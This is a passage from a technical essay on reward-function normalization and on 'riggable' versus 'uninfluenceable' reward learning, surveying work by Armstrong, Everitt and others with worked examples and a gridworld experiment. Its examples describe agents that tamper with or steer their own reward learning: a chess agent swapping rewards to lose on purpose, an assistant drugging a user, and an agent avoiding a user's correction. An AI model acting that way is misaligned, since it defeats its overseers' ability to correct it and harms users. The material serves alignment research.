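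A broad rule avoids the cycle. If these three are the only options she will ever face and are equally likely to come up, the theories have the same spread, so every rule on the list gives them the same scale. The weighted totals in the last column then determine all three choices, and she prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A. A broad rule also allows a decision to have higher stakes under one theory than under another. Sepielli had criticized Lockhart's principle for ruling this out.

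Broad rules require a measure over options, which specifies how much each possible option contributes to the average. If this measure came from the person's current beliefs about which options she will face, the exchange rate between her theories would change as she acted and learned. She might choose A knowing that she would then wish she had chosen B. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore use her fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. They normalize each theory by its expected variance across the sets of options she might face. They decided against using all conceivable options, partly because on many moral views the value of an option depends on what else is available.

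Hardly anyone can do the calculation that a broad rule requires, because it depends on knowing roughly where an option stands among everything one might ever have to choose between. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are offering a standard for what is correct, not a method for making decisions. That may be enough for a moral philosopher, but an engineer has to write down a method, and so has to specify a distribution over the situations the program might encounter.

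### Armstrong's comparison

Armstrong published an account of the joint work in 2018. He says the work failed in a certain sense, because no rule was best in every way. He treats the learner's policies as the options and values each policy by its expected utility. All the rules violate independence, and under all of them, misreporting a candidate's utilities can sometimes lead to a result that is better by its true utilities. The rules differ on three other properties.

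| Property | Range | Mean-max | Mean-min | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a candidate and its mirror image alike | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores duplicate policies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Merges worlds that differ only in irrelevant facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The range rule has all three properties, which surprised Armstrong, who calls it the dumbest of the normalizations.

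Duplicate policies can raise or lower a reward's weight, depending on the rule. Suppose the household robot can cook, wash or do nothing, and each reward gives 1 to its own job and 0 to everything else. The two rewards then have equal weight under every rule. If the cooking policy is listed twice, the average cooking reward rises to 0.5 and the average washing reward falls to 0.25. The gaps between the average and the best policy are then 0.5 and 0.75, so the mean-max rule counts cooking one and a half times as much as washing. The variance rule instead counts washing about 15 percent more than cooking. As more copies of the cooking policy are added, cooking's weight relative to washing grows without limit under the mean-max rule, while washing's advantage under the variance rule never exceeds about 41 percent in this example.

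Armstrong considers the third property a bigger worry. Suppose every day is equally likely to be a kitchen day or a hall day, and the robot finds out which before it acts. On kitchen days its actions affect only the cooking reward, and on hall days only the washing reward. Each reward has a standard deviation of 1 across the things the robot could do on the relevant day. A policy specifies what to do on both kinds of day, and each kind comes up half the time, so the expected value of each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 across policies, and the variance rule gives the two rewards equal weight.

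Now suppose that on hall days the robot can also see whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. The colour has no effect on either reward, but the robot can now follow a policy of washing under a red star and idling under a blue one. In a typical policy, a good choice for one colour partly cancels a bad choice for the other, so the standard deviation of the washing reward falls to √(¼² + ¼²), or about 0.35, while that of the cooking reward stays at 0.5. To equalize them, the variance rule makes washing count 1.41 times as much as before, which could decide what the robot does on a rare day when the two jobs compete. If the robot could distinguish a hundred equally likely colours, washing would count ten times as much.

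The range rule doesn't have this problem, because the best policy does well and the worst does badly under every colour. The two rules based on the mean also avoid it, since the overall mean is the average of the means for each colour.

A suitable measure over policies could protect the variance rule. Armstrong suggests that the measure might depend on a policy's complexity, and a policy that reacts to starlight is more complex than one that ignores it. The definition in the 2020 paper instead avoids the problem by taking the variance within each decision and averaging the results. Hall days then contribute half of 1 to the washing reward's total, and splitting them by colour leaves that contribution unchanged, at a quarter of 1 plus a quarter of 1. Armstrong's objection therefore applies to taking the variance of whole policies, as a designer would naturally do for a learner, but not to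 the rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend.

The range rule uses only the best and worst options, so it is unaffected by duplicates and irrelevant details, which change how the options in between are distributed. But ignoring the options in between also lets a 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory decide nearly everything. Any rule that resists duplicates and irrelevant details in this way has to give unlikely theories some of the same influence.

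How much they have to accept depends on which extremes count. Armstrong measures the range over the expected results of policies the agent could follow, which he says makes the rule "a bit less stupid" than measuring it over everything that might happen. Suppose the woman with the murderer at her door could save a hundred people over her lifetime at best and kill a hundred at worst. Saving her family of four then covers 4/200 of the utilitarian range. At 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, that counts for about 0.02, which outweighs the 0.01 that counts against lying, so she should lie.

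A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* still objected that the range rule makes behaviour depend on extremely far-fetched possibilities and gives overwhelming weight to any theory that doesn't count bad outcomes as bad. The commenter proposed making a dollar, or a small fraction of everything one owns, worth the same under every theory, but then noticed that this fails when a theory has diminishing returns to money. Spending less on such a theory makes each dollar worth more under it, so the rule has to reduce the theory's weight to keep the value of a dollar constant. The person then spends even less on it, until the theory gets nothing. The commenter still thought the idea was reasonable for a program learning someone's values, though not for moral uncertainty. Another commenter favoured some form of variance because it can be estimated from a random sample of a program's possible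 policies, even though nobody can list them all.

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* also drew criticism for one of its basic assumptions, that relabelling the policies should make no difference. A commenter pointed out that real policies have an internal structure, since they specify what to do after each possible observation, and that arbitrary relabelling destroys that structure. The commenter also thought that adding an impossible outcome to the model should have almost no effect, since otherwise anyone who could add one could rig the result.

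### The random dictator as a baseline

Armstrong liked the mean-max rule best, despite his own table. An agent with one utility function is supposed to improve on a random policy, and the rule makes the largest possible improvement the same for every candidate utility function. The worst possible policy is irrelevant to that task, and a scale that depends on it might invite extortion.

A random policy is hard to define. Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) gives the example of a program that chooses an option by typing its name. If it types at random, it will produce a short name more often than a long one, and it's hard to see why the length of a name should matter. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is unclear whether to count them as two possibilities or as twenty-one. A random policy will also take actions that no candidate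 reward function would favor.

Armstrong therefore replaced the random policy with a random dictator, an idea that a commenter had already raised in 2018. Write πᵢ* for the best policy for candidate i and π_rd for the policy of drawing a candidate according to the credences and following its best policy. The rule divides each utility function by the gap between the two:

Ûᵢ = Uᵢ / ( E[ Uᵢ | πᵢ* ] − E[ Uᵢ | π_rd ] )

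The learner then weights the results by their credences, adds them up and follows the policy with the highest total. It never draws a dictator. This rule can merge worlds that differ only in irrelevant facts, as the mean-max rule can, and it also ignores duplicate policies.

Unlike a real random dictatorship, the normalization can select a compromise. Suppose each of n candidates gives 1 to its own favourite option, ½ to a shared second choice, and 0 to the rest. With equal credences, all the candidates get the same scale. Before scaling, each favourite totals 1 and the second choice totals n/2, so the second choice wins whenever there are more than two candidates. Armstrong warned readers not to confuse the two procedures, since the normalization is not immune to lying.

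The rule also counts credence twice, as Armstrong himself pointed out. Suppose one candidate has credence 0.9 and another has 0.1, and the best policy for each is worth 1 to that candidate and 0 to the other. The random dictator gives the first candidate an expected value of 0.9, so its gap is 0.1 and the rule multiplies its values by ten. The second candidate has a gap of 0.9, so the rule multiplies its values by about 1.1. Multiplying by the credences as well gives weights of 9 and 0.11. The first candidate therefore has 81 times the weight of the second, although it is only nine times as probable. The same thing happens with ten equally likely candidates if nine of them agree. Armstrong mentioned fixes such as using the square root of the credence, but said that they all make the result jump in some cases, either as a credence approaches zero or as two candidates become identical. He wasn't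 sure how serious the fault was.

A commenter found a way to sabotage the rule. If candidates could choose which policy to submit to the random dictator, one might submit a policy that is slightly worse for itself but terrible for the others. The table gives an example with two candidates of equal credence.

| Option | Value to candidate 1 | Value to candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 |
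| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.99 | −9 |

If candidate 1 submits W and candidate 2 submits X, both have a gap of 0.5, so they get equal weight and the learner chooses the compromise Y. If candidate 1 submits Z instead, candidate 2's expected value under the random dictator is only −4, so its gap grows to 5 and its weight falls to a tenth of what it was. The learner then chooses W, which scores 1 under candidate 1, compared with 0.4 for Y.

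The learner works out each candidate reward's best policy itself, so the candidates don't submit anything. But the same shift can occur by accident if Z is worth exactly 1 under candidate 1. W and Z are then both best under candidate 1, and how the program breaks the tie determines candidate 2's weight.

Another commenter asked what happens when the learner discovers a fact that changes the stakes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the universe is large, and that total utilitarianism has a thousand times as much at stake in a large universe as in a small one. Normalizing by the average gives it stakes of about 91 if the universe is large and 0.09 if it is small, so a person could end up devoting nearly all their efforts to it or almost none, depending on one astronomical discovery. Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size. He noted that this would give total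 utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and asked whether anyone saw an obvious improvement.

Unlike the other rules, the random-dictator rule makes each candidate's scale depend on the credences. Suppose the household robot's levers raise the credence in cooking from 0.5 to 0.9, and the best policy for each job earns no reward on the other. The relative weight of cooking then rises from 1 to 81, compared with 1 to 9 under the other rules.

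## Rigging as a property of the learning process, 2017 to 2020

Every rule for a common scale changes the candidate rewards and leaves the credences alone. Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics instead constrains the process that produces the credences. In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues published a more general theory of such processes, aiming to find out which ones give a learner any chance to steer.

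In their model, the learner takes an action, receives an observation, takes another action, and so on for n turns. The full record is a complete history, written hₙ. A learning process, written ρ, gives each candidate reward R a probability once the history is complete:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

This definition covers many processes that nobody would call learning, such as a robot writing down its favourite reward and then reading it. It defines the probabilities for complete histories because the probabilities may not exist earlier, when the chance of ending up with a given reward can still depend on what the learner does next.

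### One child, three sets of beliefs

The child who takes career advice follows a fixed learning process of asking one parent and adopting the answer. There are four possible environments. In BB both parents would answer "banker", in DD both would answer "doctor", in BD the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and in DB the reverse. Whether the child can steer depends on how likely each environment is.

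| What the child believes | Expected credence in "banker" after asking the mother | After asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, equally likely | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four equally likely | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not change. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each reward a probability in each environment μ, such that for every complete history

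P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

where ξ is the learner's prior over environments. The history then matters only as evidence about μ. If the parents are sure to agree, η makes banker the right reward in BB and doctor the right one in DD, and asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

The weaker condition concerns averages. Let e(hₙ) be the mixture of candidates that the learner ends up with, each weighted by its final credence. A process is unriggable if, from every partial history hₘ, the expected mixture

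Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e(hₙ)

is the same for every policy π. With two different candidates, this just means that no policy can change the expected credences. It is the same condition under which the constants dropped out of the learner's objective.

Uninfluenceable learning processes are always unriggable, because their credences in rewards follow from their beliefs about the environment, and honest inquiry does not change the expected value of those beliefs.

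The middle row of the table shows that the reverse can fail. If the mother answers "banker", the child becomes certain of banker while BB and BD are both still possible, so η would have to make banker the right reward in BD. But if the father answers "doctor", DD and BD are both still possible, so η would also have to make doctor the right reward in BD, and no rule can do both.

Normalization cannot make a riggable process unriggable unless it makes the candidate reward functions identical, because changing a reward's scale or zero point does not change anyone's credences. Normalization can only change how much the learner gains by rigging.

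It takes very little to make rigging possible. The post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward by admitting users to the hidden parts of a forum if they know the password. As long as the bot can only send a fixed message asking for the password, it can't affect who knows the password. Once it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then let them all in.

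### A chess player that wants to lose

Unriggable processes still allow some manipulation. According to the post *uninfluenceable agents*, a learner waiting for a slow human to choose between two rewards might pick one at random instead. If the human was equally likely to choose either, the random choice doesn't change the expected credences.

Armstrong and colleagues give a worse case. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side. On heads it plays White and gets a point if White wins. On tails it plays Black and gets a point if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward has an expected credence of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent gets its point for losing, which is much easier than winning. Ignoring draws, if it normally wins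 half its games and can always lose on purpose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

Normalization doesn't help here. Both rewards run from 0 to 1 and are mirror images except for draws, so the range, mean-max and variance rules all give them the same scale. The agent still gains by matching the reward to the side it plays. This is the same kind of steering as in the version of Cake or Death where the answer is always "the easy option", and it needs the same remedy. *uninfluenceable agents* describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given all the background information about the universe. Given that the coin will land heads, the swap changes the final credence in White's reward from 1 to 0, so this process is influenceable.

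Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with treatment effects in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). In an unriggable process, the agent's decision has no average effect on the reward function, while in an uninfluenceable one it has no effect in any individual case. Similarly, a drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient.

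### The partial converse

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of environments is large enough. The counterpart produces the same observations with the same probabilities and the same expected mixture after every history, so it has the same best policy.

For the child who finds all four environments equally likely, one counterpart assigns these rewards:

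- in BB, 3/2 of the banker reward minus 1/2 of the doctor reward
- in DD, 3/2 of the doctor reward minus 1/2 of the banker reward
- in BD and DB, half of each

If the mother answers "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their rewards is the banker reward. The same holds for the other answers, although no environment has banker or doctor as its actual reward. Another counterpart gives double the banker reward in BB, double the doctor reward in DD, and zero when the parents disagree.

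Sometimes the larger set has to include impossible environments. Suppose both parents write down their answers in advance. The child picks one parent, then sees both answers and so learns which environment is real. In BD, the right reward would have to be banker if the child picked the mother and doctor if the father. The proof avoids this contradiction by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The chess example would need worlds where how the coin lands depends on whether the agent has swapped its rewards. The converse gives a designer little reassurance, because the chess agent still loses its games on purpose.

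The post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural counterpart. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" and "doctor" as often as before, but both parents' answers now depend on a single fact, the ghost's opinion.

Without a common cause, the process is unriggable only as long as BD and DB happen to be equally likely, and almost anything the child learns could upset that. If the mother's diary reveals that she is 90 percent likely to answer "banker" and the father is still at 50 percent, the child can raise the expected credence in banker by asking her, so the process has become riggable. When the ghost is the common cause of both answers, a page from its diary would change the probabilities of both parents' answers equally, and the process would stay unriggable.

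### Losing on every candidate

With the rewards as Armstrong wrote them, the household robot's best plan is to cook and then walk to the cooking lever. This plan scores 0.80 on the cooking reward and −0.20 on the washing reward, while switching off straight after cooking would score 0.95 and −0.05. The robot gives up 0.15 on each candidate reward only to change which one counts.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if there is another policy whose worst possible outcome is better than the first policy's best, according to every candidate reward function.

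A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* offered a more disturbing example. An assistant can give a person heroin or first ask whether they want to try it. If it gives them the drug without asking, it will see their ecstasy and adopt a reward function that assigns 5 to giving the drug without asking and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will adopt a function that assigns −1 to giving the drug without asking and 1 to asking. Asking scores two points higher on both functions, but the assistant gives the drug without asking because that scores 5 on the function it would then adopt, while asking would lead it to adopt the function on which asking scores 1.

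An unriggable learner that follows its best policy never sacrifices reward in this way. Suppose it did, and some other policy was certain to do better on every candidate. Then for each candidate we could choose a threshold below every outcome of the other policy and above every outcome of the best policy. We then average the thresholds, weighted by the learner's final credences. The learner cannot shift its expected credences, so the expected value of this average is the same under both policies. The other policy's expected reward would be above that value and the best policy's below it, which contradicts the assumption that the best policy is best.

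The result covers only losses that are certain. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out that an unriggable learner can reasonably choose a policy that is worse on average for every candidate reward. For example, it might find out which of two equally likely rewards is right and then pursue that one, scoring 1 on the right reward and −2 on the wrong one. Doing nothing would score 0 on both. This policy averages −0.5 on each, but it always scores 1 on the reward that turns out to be right.

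Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of the candidate reward functions makes the learner's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An affine relabelling replaces each candidate with another reward function and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two candidates becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

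The example of the child who knows that the parents disagree can illustrate the proof. Asking the mother leads to the banker reward, and asking the father leads to the doctor reward. We replace these two rewards as follows.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| New banker reward | 1 | 2 |
| New doctor reward | −1 | 0 |

The child asks the mother and gets 1, because asking the father would make the doctor reward count and yield 0. Yet asking the father scores one point higher on each reward. The general proof takes the last point at which two actions lead to different expected mixtures and builds similar rewards around that choice. The other half of the theorem is easier, because relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, and unriggable learners never sacrifice reward in this way.

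The theorem describes a worst case, because a relabelling can do more than change units. It can replace the banker reward with one unrelated to banking, so a riggable process may be harmless for the candidates a designer has in mind. The heroin example and the table are also unusually easy to fix, because the two rewards in each differ only by a constant. The range rule would make them identical and remove the gain. The robot's two rewards differ in how they score pizzas and mud, and no choice of constants makes them the same.

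An outside observer can't always tell that a learner is steering. For any learning process, we can define a single reward function that gives each history its average reward under the final credences. An agent certain of that function from the start would have nothing to learn and no way to influence its reward function, but it would act exactly like the original learner. Armstrong and colleagues therefore apply their definitions to the learning process rather than to the agent's behaviour.

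### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a four-by-three grid laid out like the household robot's. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The banker reward gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward. Until then, the agent gives each reward a credence of one half.

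The standard agent used this learning process. A second, counterfactual agent used whatever reward the mother would have named if the agent had walked straight to her. That hypothetical answer was treated as correct when both agents were scored. The agents were trained with Q-learning, and the training was repeated 1,000 times for each set-up.

| What the parents would answer | Standard agent, by its own credences | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
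|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents end up with the money. The counterfactual agent takes it in one turn, but the standard agent needs five because it first walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted. The standard agent's credence in the banker reward reaches 1 only if the history contains her answer, so knowing what she would say isn't enough. The trip lowers its score by 0.4 points on both rewards.

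In the second case, the standard agent avoids both parents because either would answer "doctor", and the agent could then earn at most 0.7. Instead it stays uncertain and takes the money, which is worth 4.9 by its own credences (half of 10, minus 0.1) but wastes a turn by the correct reward.

In the third case, the process is unriggable, and the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It averages 5.2 points when the parents agree, but scores −0.3 when they disagree because it fetches the wrong thing, so its true average is 2.45. This figure depends on the designers' decision to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the agent would have been right to ask him, and its true average would have been 5.2. The loss in the second case doesn't depend on this choice, since both parents would give the same answer.

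### Two repairs

The counterfactual agent applies a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with a reward written in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximize the reward that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can only find out what that reward is. If it is told to maximize the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write one itself. If it is told to maximize the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it again gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

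To apply the method, the designer chooses a default policy π. In each environment, the new process gives a reward the probability it would have had under the old process if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) P(R | hₙ, ρ)

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. They can help it work out which environment it is in, but they can't change the answer.

The second repair is purely algebraic and makes a process unriggable by adding corrections. Suppose one button makes cooking the robot's reward, while another lets a coin choose between cooking and washing. Let R be the cooking reward and R′ the washing reward, and let pressing the first button be the default. The expected mixture is R after the first button and ½R + ½R′ after the second. The repair adds the difference, ½R − ½R′, to whatever the robot learns after pressing the second button. If the coin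 chooses cooking, the final reward is

R + ½R − ½R′ = 3/2 R − 1/2 R′

and if it chooses washing, the final reward is ½R + ½R′. These average out to R, so pressing the second button no longer shifts the expected reward function.

However, 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ has a negative weight on washing. A robot with this reward does better if the floor stays dirty, which neither candidate rewards. This can happen because the repair only controls the average, so a reward that moves too far one way has to balance one that doesn't move far enough the other way. Compensation, by contrast, only adds a number to the agent's reward, so it does not change the agent's goal after the switch.

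The repair also requires the designer to choose a normalization that puts the candidate reward functions on a common scale. If the designer had written the washing reward in units a tenth the size, the robot would have had ten times as much reason to keep the floor dirty.

### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal diagrams to study closely related problems. They look for paths that lead from an agent's action, through a change in its reward function, to more reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function to get more reward.

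In their example, the agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but its program mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The outcome then depends on how the agent predicts its own future behaviour. If it foresees that a corrected reward function would make it act differently, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, much like the agent in the naive version of Cake or Death. If it plans as though its current function will always guide it, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds. The commenter with the heroin example had proposed something similar, with the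 assistant acting on its current estimate and updating only afterwards.

The other remedy is uninfluenceable learning. Everitt and colleagues introduce it as learning whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build it. One treats the user's intended reward as a hidden fact and everything the user provides as evidence about it, and the other is the counterfactual method.

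Armstrong compared the two frameworks and found that they largely translate into each other. Everitt and colleagues divide each observation into states, which the reward function evaluates, and data, which inform the agent about the reward function. Adding this division to Armstrong's model makes the two frameworks' causal diagrams for uninfluenceable learning look almost the same.

Everitt and colleagues are more explicit about what can still go wrong. Under their assumptions, an agent of either kind would influence what the user tells it only to get more information. That is usually welcome, but the agent might also interrogate the user by force.

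Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact also requires the designer to specify how the user's behaviour depends on that reward, because the agent never observes it. A common assumption is that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this may not hold for data the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual method doesn't need this assumption if the agent can learn how users update reward functions. But the agent may then ignore a real correction because the user would not have made it under the default policy.

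Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two remedies. The agent would learn in an uninfluenceable way but plan as though nobody will replace its learning process, so that it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process.

### What has to be settled in advance

A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to learn whether humans prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, it is learning a fact about the world, but it will draw the wrong conclusion half the time. Working out which guard is honest before asking may be more accurate, but it also lets the AI steer the result. If death would be easier to provide, the AI can stop investigating once it suspects that the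 honest guard will say "cake".

The condition also doesn't protect people from an agent pursuing a reward that is already fixed. A commenter on the same post described an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is how much its teacher smiles. Nothing can change that certainty, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter thought the mathematical approach was probably a dead end without a further condition separating the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

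There may also be no suitable fact to learn. In the comments on *uninfluenceable agents*, one reader described the pessimistic view that people's ultimate values don't exist when the learner starts, because people construct them by reflecting over time. Another replied that the values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, and asked why, if they weren't, anyone should care where the reflection leads.

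Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if humans can modify a learning process while it is running, it will "almost certainly be riggable", because the agent can influence the humans. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to settle a great deal before they switch the agent on, including exactly what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The paper leaves open whether there is a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and to correct later.

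## What range, variance and Borda do to the gain from steering

Normalizing the candidate reward functions generally leaves a riggable process riggable, but it might remove the learner's gain from rigging it. Philosophers designed these rules for moral theories whose credences don't change, and the researchers who studied steering mostly took the candidates' reward values as given. Nobody seems to have published a test of how the rules affect the gain from steering, but the standard examples are small enough to work through by hand.

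If a learner can make itself certain of one candidate reward, the most it can then expect is that candidate's peak. The most it can expect without changing its credences is its mixed value, the highest credence-weighted total that any single policy achieves. The gain from steering is the peak minus the mixed value, minus any reward the learner loses by going to the lever or the person who will settle which candidate is correct.

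### How high the peaks are

A robot can cook any of 101 dishes for an owner who is either picky or easy-going. The picky owner likes one dish and dislikes the other hundred equally, while the easy-going owner likes a hundred equally and dislikes one. The table gives the peak of each candidate reward under several rules.

| Rule | What scores zero | Peak, picky owner | Peak, easy-going owner |
|---|---|---|---|
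| Range | Worst dish | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | Average dish | 10 | 0.1 |
| Variance | Worst dish | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Mean-max | Average dish | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-max | Worst dish | 1.01 | 101 |
| Borda score | Middle of the ranking | 100 | 1 |
| Any of these scales | The owner's own favourite | 0 | 0 |

Under the variance rule with the average at zero, a single liked option among n gets √(n − 1) and each of the others gets −1/√(n − 1). If all but one of the options are liked instead, the peak is only 1/√(n − 1). These are the highest and lowest possible peaks for a candidate with n options, so with 101 dishes peaks can differ by a factor of a hundred. A robot that could steer between the two would choose the picky owner, who likes only one dish. This is the reverse of the usual worry, since the picky owner is harder to please by luck. The variance rule rewards doing better than the average dish, and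 the best dish can beat the average by more when nearly every other dish is bad.

The Borda score has the same bias. A single favourite has n − 1 options below it, but when t options tie for first place, each has only n − t below it. MacAskill and colleagues suggest stretching the scores of rankings with ties until their variances match, but this leaves the ratio between these two owners at a hundred to one.

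The range rule gives both owners the same peak because of where it sets zero, not because of its scale. The variance rule also gives these two candidates the same scale, since one is the mirror image of the other, but its peaks are equal or unequal depending on which dish scores zero. Every candidate's best option must get the same number, but it can be any number, because adding one constant to all the candidates changes nothing when the credences sum to 1. A designer can therefore equalize the peaks under any scale by setting each candidate's zero at its own peak.

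The range rule is sometimes enough to remove the gain from steering. The wristband robot of Armstrong and O'Rourke can earn at most 1 point at the bar from a visitor with a wristband and at most 0 from a visitor without, so it gives everybody a wristband. The range rule doesn't change the scores for visitors with wristbands but adds 1 to the scores for visitors without, so a correct refusal now also earns a point. Every visitor is then worth exactly 1 point at the bar, and only the penalties at the entrance affect the robot's choice. Its expected score is 299/300 of a point if it judges by appearance and 199/200 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it judges by appearance, as the designers intended.

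### Rules that come close

Several published rules equalize peaks, or nearly do, for other reasons. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) look for good policies when the designer knows only a set of reward functions that might be right. They define a policy's regret on a reward function as its shortfall from the best policy for that function, which puts every peak at zero, and they choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. They prefer this to comparing worst-case totals because a reward function on which no policy scores well would dominate that comparison. Their method also asks the user questions, such as whether the reward for some action is at least b, but the procedure that selects the questions gains nothing from getting one answer rather than another.

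Regret still depends on the reward function's scale. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that multiplying a reward function by ten raises a policy's regret from 1 to 10. It therefore defines proportional regret, the share of attainable value that a policy loses, which equals 1 minus the policy's range-normalized value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a scale on which a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1, but uses it only to compare results across tasks after learning ends.

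The mean-max rule has a closer link to learning. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, the gap between the average and the best option is exactly how much utility an agent completely ignorant of its own utility function would give up to discover it, since otherwise it would act at random. The rule makes this gap the same for every candidate, so every discovery is worth the same to such an agent. A learner that can find a sensible compromise between the candidates would give up less.

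A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* proposed a normalization for an agent with ten hypotheses about its utility. For each hypothesis, the agent would sample about nine random actions, set the utility of the worst of them to 0 and set the utility of the best of all possible actions to 1. About a tenth of the possible actions would then score below 0, possibly low enough to rule them out, but no action could have an enormous positive score. Every hypothesis would peak at 1, though the commenter was worried about extreme values rather than steering.

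The other, under *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, would scale each utility function so that the policy the agent actually follows scores exactly one point less than the best policy for that function. If the policy it follows scores zero, a learner using this scale would gain exactly one point by steering to any candidate, so the scale makes the gains equal but does not remove them. The commenter had hoped that a function's weight would fall when the agent's policy scored well on it, then noticed that the weight rises, because the rule divides by the shortfall and the shortfall gets smaller.

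### Certainty pays even when the peaks are equal

Suppose two candidate reward functions each have a maximum of 1, each one's best policy scores 0 under the other, and a compromise policy scores 0.7 under both. If the learner has a credence of 0.9 in one candidate, it does best to follow that candidate's best policy, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. If its credence in each candidate is between 0.3 and 0.7, it does best to follow the compromise policy, which gives 0.7. It can expect a reward of 1 only if it is certain which candidate is correct.

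This pattern is general. The value of any fixed policy changes along a straight line as the credence changes, and the mixed value at each credence is the height of the highest line. The resulting curve is convex, so it never rises above the straight line joining its ends. When the candidates have equal peaks, the ends are level, so becoming certain of any candidate never lowers the learner's expected score. It raises the score unless some policy is already best for every candidate the learner still considers possible.

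This is familiar and welcome in honest learning. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) proves that a planner's value is convex in its beliefs and that a perfect observation never has negative value. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the intuition in one of their proofs, where they treat an uninformative action as an informative one whose result the agent does not see.

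But the curve is the same whether the learner becomes certain from evidence or by steering. In the example with the compromise, suppose the candidates are cooking and washing, and the robot is 90 percent sure of cooking. An honest answer from the owner would raise its expected score from 0.9 to 1. So would a lever that fixed the reward as cooking, or one that fixed it as washing, even though the robot thinks washing is 90 percent likely to be wrong. If the washing lever is closer than the owner or the other lever, the robot pulls it.

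The robot would even pull a lever that gives it false certainty rather than consult a witness who leaves it with some justified doubt. Suppose it starts with equal credence in the two candidates, and the witness is right nine times out of ten. Consulting the witness leaves it with a credence of 0.9 in one candidate or the other, which is worth 0.9. Pulling a lever at the same distance is worth 1.

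The range rule does at least limit the gain from steering. With two equally likely candidates, the learner can always expect at least 0.5 by optimizing for one of them, so certainty can add at most another 0.5. The gain reaches that limit when one candidate is the negative of the other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out that reversing a reward function's sign flips every policy's proportional regret, so a policy that loses 20 percent on one function loses 80 percent on the other. No policy can guarantee a loss below one half until the learner finds out which function is right.

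The household robot with two levers illustrates what is left. In this table, each candidate's own peak is set to zero, so every number is a loss relative to that peak. The columns are the same three versions of the washing reward as before.

| Plan | As written | Washing × 10 | Washing + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and wash, touch no lever | −0.10 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Cook only, touch no lever | −0.25 | −2.50 | −0.25 |
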